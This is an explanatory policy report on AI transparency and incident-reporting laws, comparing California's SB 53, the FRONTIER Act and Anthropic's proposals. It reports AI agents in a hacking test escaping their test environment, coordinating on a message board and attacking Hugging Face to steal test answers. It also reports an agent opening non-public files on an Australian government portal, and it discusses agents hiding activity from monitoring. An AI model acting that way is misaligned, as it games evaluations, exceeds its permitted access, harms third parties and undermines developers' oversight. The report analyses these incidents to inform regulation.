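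1. Developers publish their safety frameworks and test results, so outsiders can compare what they promised with what they did.
2. The state can punish a developer that lies or breaks its promises.
3. The documents and incident reports give lawmakers evidence for better rules later.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an index that has tracked what AI companies disclose since 2023. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Of these questions, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it. Most of the companies reported on their own practices, but for six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers had to gather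 the information themselves.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, says the researchers set a higher bar for several questions. They also added new companies, including low scorers such as xAI. But several companies in both editions lost points too, from 2 at Amazon and 5 at Anthropic to 14 at OpenAI and 37 at Mistral. The clearest case is AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. This supports Anthropic's argument that companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures.

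The index is much weaker evidence on whether a legal duty would change how companies behave. It measures what companies publish rather than how safely they act, and many of its questions cover topics that SB 53 does not, such as training data and water use. No later edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so there are no scores from after the law took effect.

Some evidence suggests that companies disclose more when asked. When the researchers began requiring companies to submit reports in 2024, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions. In 2025, companies that had signed the European Union's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the rest, though more open companies may simply have been more willing to sign.

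Five companies in the 2025 index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. A legal minimum might therefore have the largest effect on companies that publish very little.

The index also found that companies usually publish the results of their risk tests, but often without enough detail about the methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. This makes developers' promises harder to check. SB 53 doesn't solve the problem, because it sets no standard for how detailed the results must be.

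### What SB 53 has produced

There doesn't seem to be a public count of the frameworks developers have published under SB 53. Anthropic and xAI have each published one, though Bullock called xAI's cursory. No official count of incident reports was due in 2026 either. The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's reporting schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

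In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog organization, tried to hold OpenAI to its promises by alleging that it had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported the group's argument that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

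This is roughly how the theory should work, since the group identified an alleged breach without any special access. But a developer writes its own framework, so it benefits from wording vague enough to excuse what it did. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have followed by early December.

The Hugging Face attack showed a larger weakness. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their closed test environment and attacked the platform, essentially to steal the answers. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

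Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. LawAI found that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident did not apply. The remaining kind, deception of the developer, counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI could argue that the agents were in a hacking test and that an attack on one company did not show a risk of mass death. The state could reply that the test was not designed to see whether the agents would deceive OpenAI. LawAI thought it possible, but far from clear, that the attack met parts of this definition.

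OpenAI and a group of outside investigators made the details public anyway. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 and sign the narrower law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The article mentions no claim under SB 53. Bonta alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested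 its models under strict controls. OpenAI responded that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI.

Bonta's allegation about those assurances resembles a claim under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. He may have preferred the older laws because they allow a court to order a company to change its practices, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines. The lawsuit shows that a state can take a developer to court without a disclosure law.

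Lawmakers learned a lot about AI risks in 2026, but mostly from what OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators chose to publish. In September, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general, including Bonta, cited the recent incidents when they urged Congress to regulate large AI models.

Reports under SB 53 might have added little. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers' summaries of the risks from internal use are confidential.

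Still, the law's failure to cover the attack was informative. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that by late August OpenAI was asking California to amend the law to "expand safeguards". In November, Ziosi and colleagues also wanted the state to ensure it is told enough about serious incidents. They call SB 53 a critical first step. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the law: one of its writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, is at OpenAI.

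### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards.

If the pledge had been in a framework that SB 53 covers, Anthropic would have had 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The FRONTIER Act sets the same deadline for a justification. Journalists and customers could then have criticized the change, but neither law would have let officials order Anthropic to keep the pledge.

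SB 53 may not have required even that much. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework would meet its legal duties, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law. Anthropic had no duty under SB 53 to justify dropping the pledge unless the compliance framework also contained it.

In the same announcement, Anthropic claimed that the law ensured developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Anthropic was open about abandoning this commitment, but the law may have had nothing to do with that openness.

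Any developer could likewise put modest promises in the legal document and ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. It could then drop the voluntary pledges whenever it liked, though California's ban on misleading statements should stop it from claiming to still follow them, at least if the claim concerned catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, has warned that many frontier developers are quietly retreating from their commitments, according to KQED.

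A company's written pledge also doesn't always predict what it will do. Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although no law required it to.

### A test case with dates

The deadline that makes incident reporting look like the easiest duty to enforce depends heavily on when the clock starts, as an incident in Australia shows. If these dates are right, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

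The table shows what three of the proposals would have required if they had been in force. The deadlines depend on the exact day in August, so the table gives them for the earliest and latest possible days.

| | Would OpenAI have had to report? | To whom | Deadline if it learned on 1 August | Deadline if it learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | No | Nobody | None | None |
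| Anthropic, June 2026 | Probably not | A US government agency | 16 August | 15 September |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unclear; depends on "loss of control" | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 4 August | 3 September |

Anthropic's July 2025 text has no duty to report incidents. Under it, OpenAI would have had to publish a system card when it deployed a new model, but it would not have had to disclose the Australian incident.

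Anthropic's June 2026 text includes such a duty, but it counts loss of control only if the model causes "death or bodily injury", and presumably nobody was injured when the agent opened files on a portal. The incident wasn't a theft of model weights or a catastrophe, so the only remaining category is deception, which Anthropic defines much as California does. If the agent had deliberately hidden its activity from OpenAI's monitoring, that might count, but only if OpenAI also concluded that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. For the same reasons, Anthropic's text probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack.

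The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. It doesn't define the phrase. It directs the Under Secretary to set criteria for other terms, such as a "substantial modification" of a model, but not for this one.

A regulator could argue that OpenAI lost control when its agent accessed files without authorization. The sponsors also left out California's injury condition, which suggests they wanted to cover harmless escapes. OpenAI could reply that it could have switched the agent off at any time, so the agent made a mistake rather than escaped. Both readings seem reasonable.

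If the Act did apply, OpenAI would have been late on 10 September whichever day in August it learned of the incident, and each day of delay could have cost it up to $1 million. Telling the Australian government would not have satisfied the Act, because the report has to go to the Under Secretary.

None of the three texts would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The notice rule that OpenAI proposed in California might have, if the agent had bypassed security controls during development or evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would let the public report incidents, so an Australian official who noticed the intrusion might have been able to file a report. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public.

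The Act's 72-hour deadline would have made less difference than it seems, because the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI learned of the incident, 44 to 74 days after it happened. A report filed on the last permitted day would have reached the Under Secretary 47 to 77 days after the incident. If an automatic monitor had flagged the agent in June but nobody had read the alert, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI had already "learned" enough for the 72 hours to start.

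Slow discovery is a general problem. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation records for unauthorized activity and expected the search might take months. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations.

A reporting deadline that starts only when a developer discovers an incident gives the developer little reason to look for incidents, because it can't be late in reporting one it hasn't found. A duty to monitor agents while they work would address this better than a shorter deadline.

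### Does disclosure without standards change much?

People who want stricter rules object that a developer like the imaginary Alder, which tests each model for an afternoon, can comply while doing very little. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Supporters reply that lawmakers don't yet know which standards to set. Brookings describes California as betting that disclosure can create "the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need". Ziosi and colleagues also point out that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so it makes sense to let them design their own precautions and have the government check the results.

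This reply is good for tests of dangerous capabilities, where methods are still changing, but much weaker for incidents. A rule that developers must warn an organization when their agent has broken into its computers doesn't depend on a mature science of AI evaluation.

The reply also depends on the evidence arriving in time. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get its first yearly incident report by 1 January 2028, with details combined and names removed. Only eleven months after proposing disclosure rules, Anthropic said they were not enough on their own.

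### Could disclosure rules become costly or reveal secrets?

Opponents of regulation worry that a light duty will become a heavy one. The FRONTIER Act gives some grounds for that worry, because the Under Secretary could add to the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. If officials added requirements and never removed any, developers could end up with the kind of long checklist that Amodei criticized in Anthropic's own policy.

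A duty to search for past incidents could also be expensive, whereas publishing a framework and a system card costs relatively little. OpenAI's review used about 7,000 graphics processors and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Infobae. At that rate, a laboratory that had only just passed the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $50 million in revenue over three years would spend that amount in 100 days. It would probably have far fewer records to search, though, and monitoring agents as they worked should be cheaper than reconstructing months of activity afterwards.

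The worry about secrets is reasonable. A detailed account of how a developer blocks questions about pathogens could help someone get around the block, and competitors would like to know how it trains its models. But companies may also use secrecy to avoid ordinary questions. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which lists Anthropic's answers for the 2025 index, gives it credit for 3 of the first 18 questions, which all concern training data. For most of the others, the report says the information is proprietary. It says this even about why Anthropic uses synthetic data, which is training data that AI models generate.

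Anthropic's proposals don't cover training data, so these answers don't contradict its support for a disclosure law. But they show how much a company could withhold if a law let it decide what counts as a trade secret.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit this. A developer may redact trade secrets, its methods of preventing risks, and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted information for at least five years, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

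This protects secrets reasonably well, but the public would still know less than the government. Suppose Birch, the imaginary developer that promised six weeks of biology tests, stopped after two. If it treated its test schedule as a secret, readers of its transparency report couldn't tell that it had stopped early. The Under Secretary's office could tell if someone there read the full copy.
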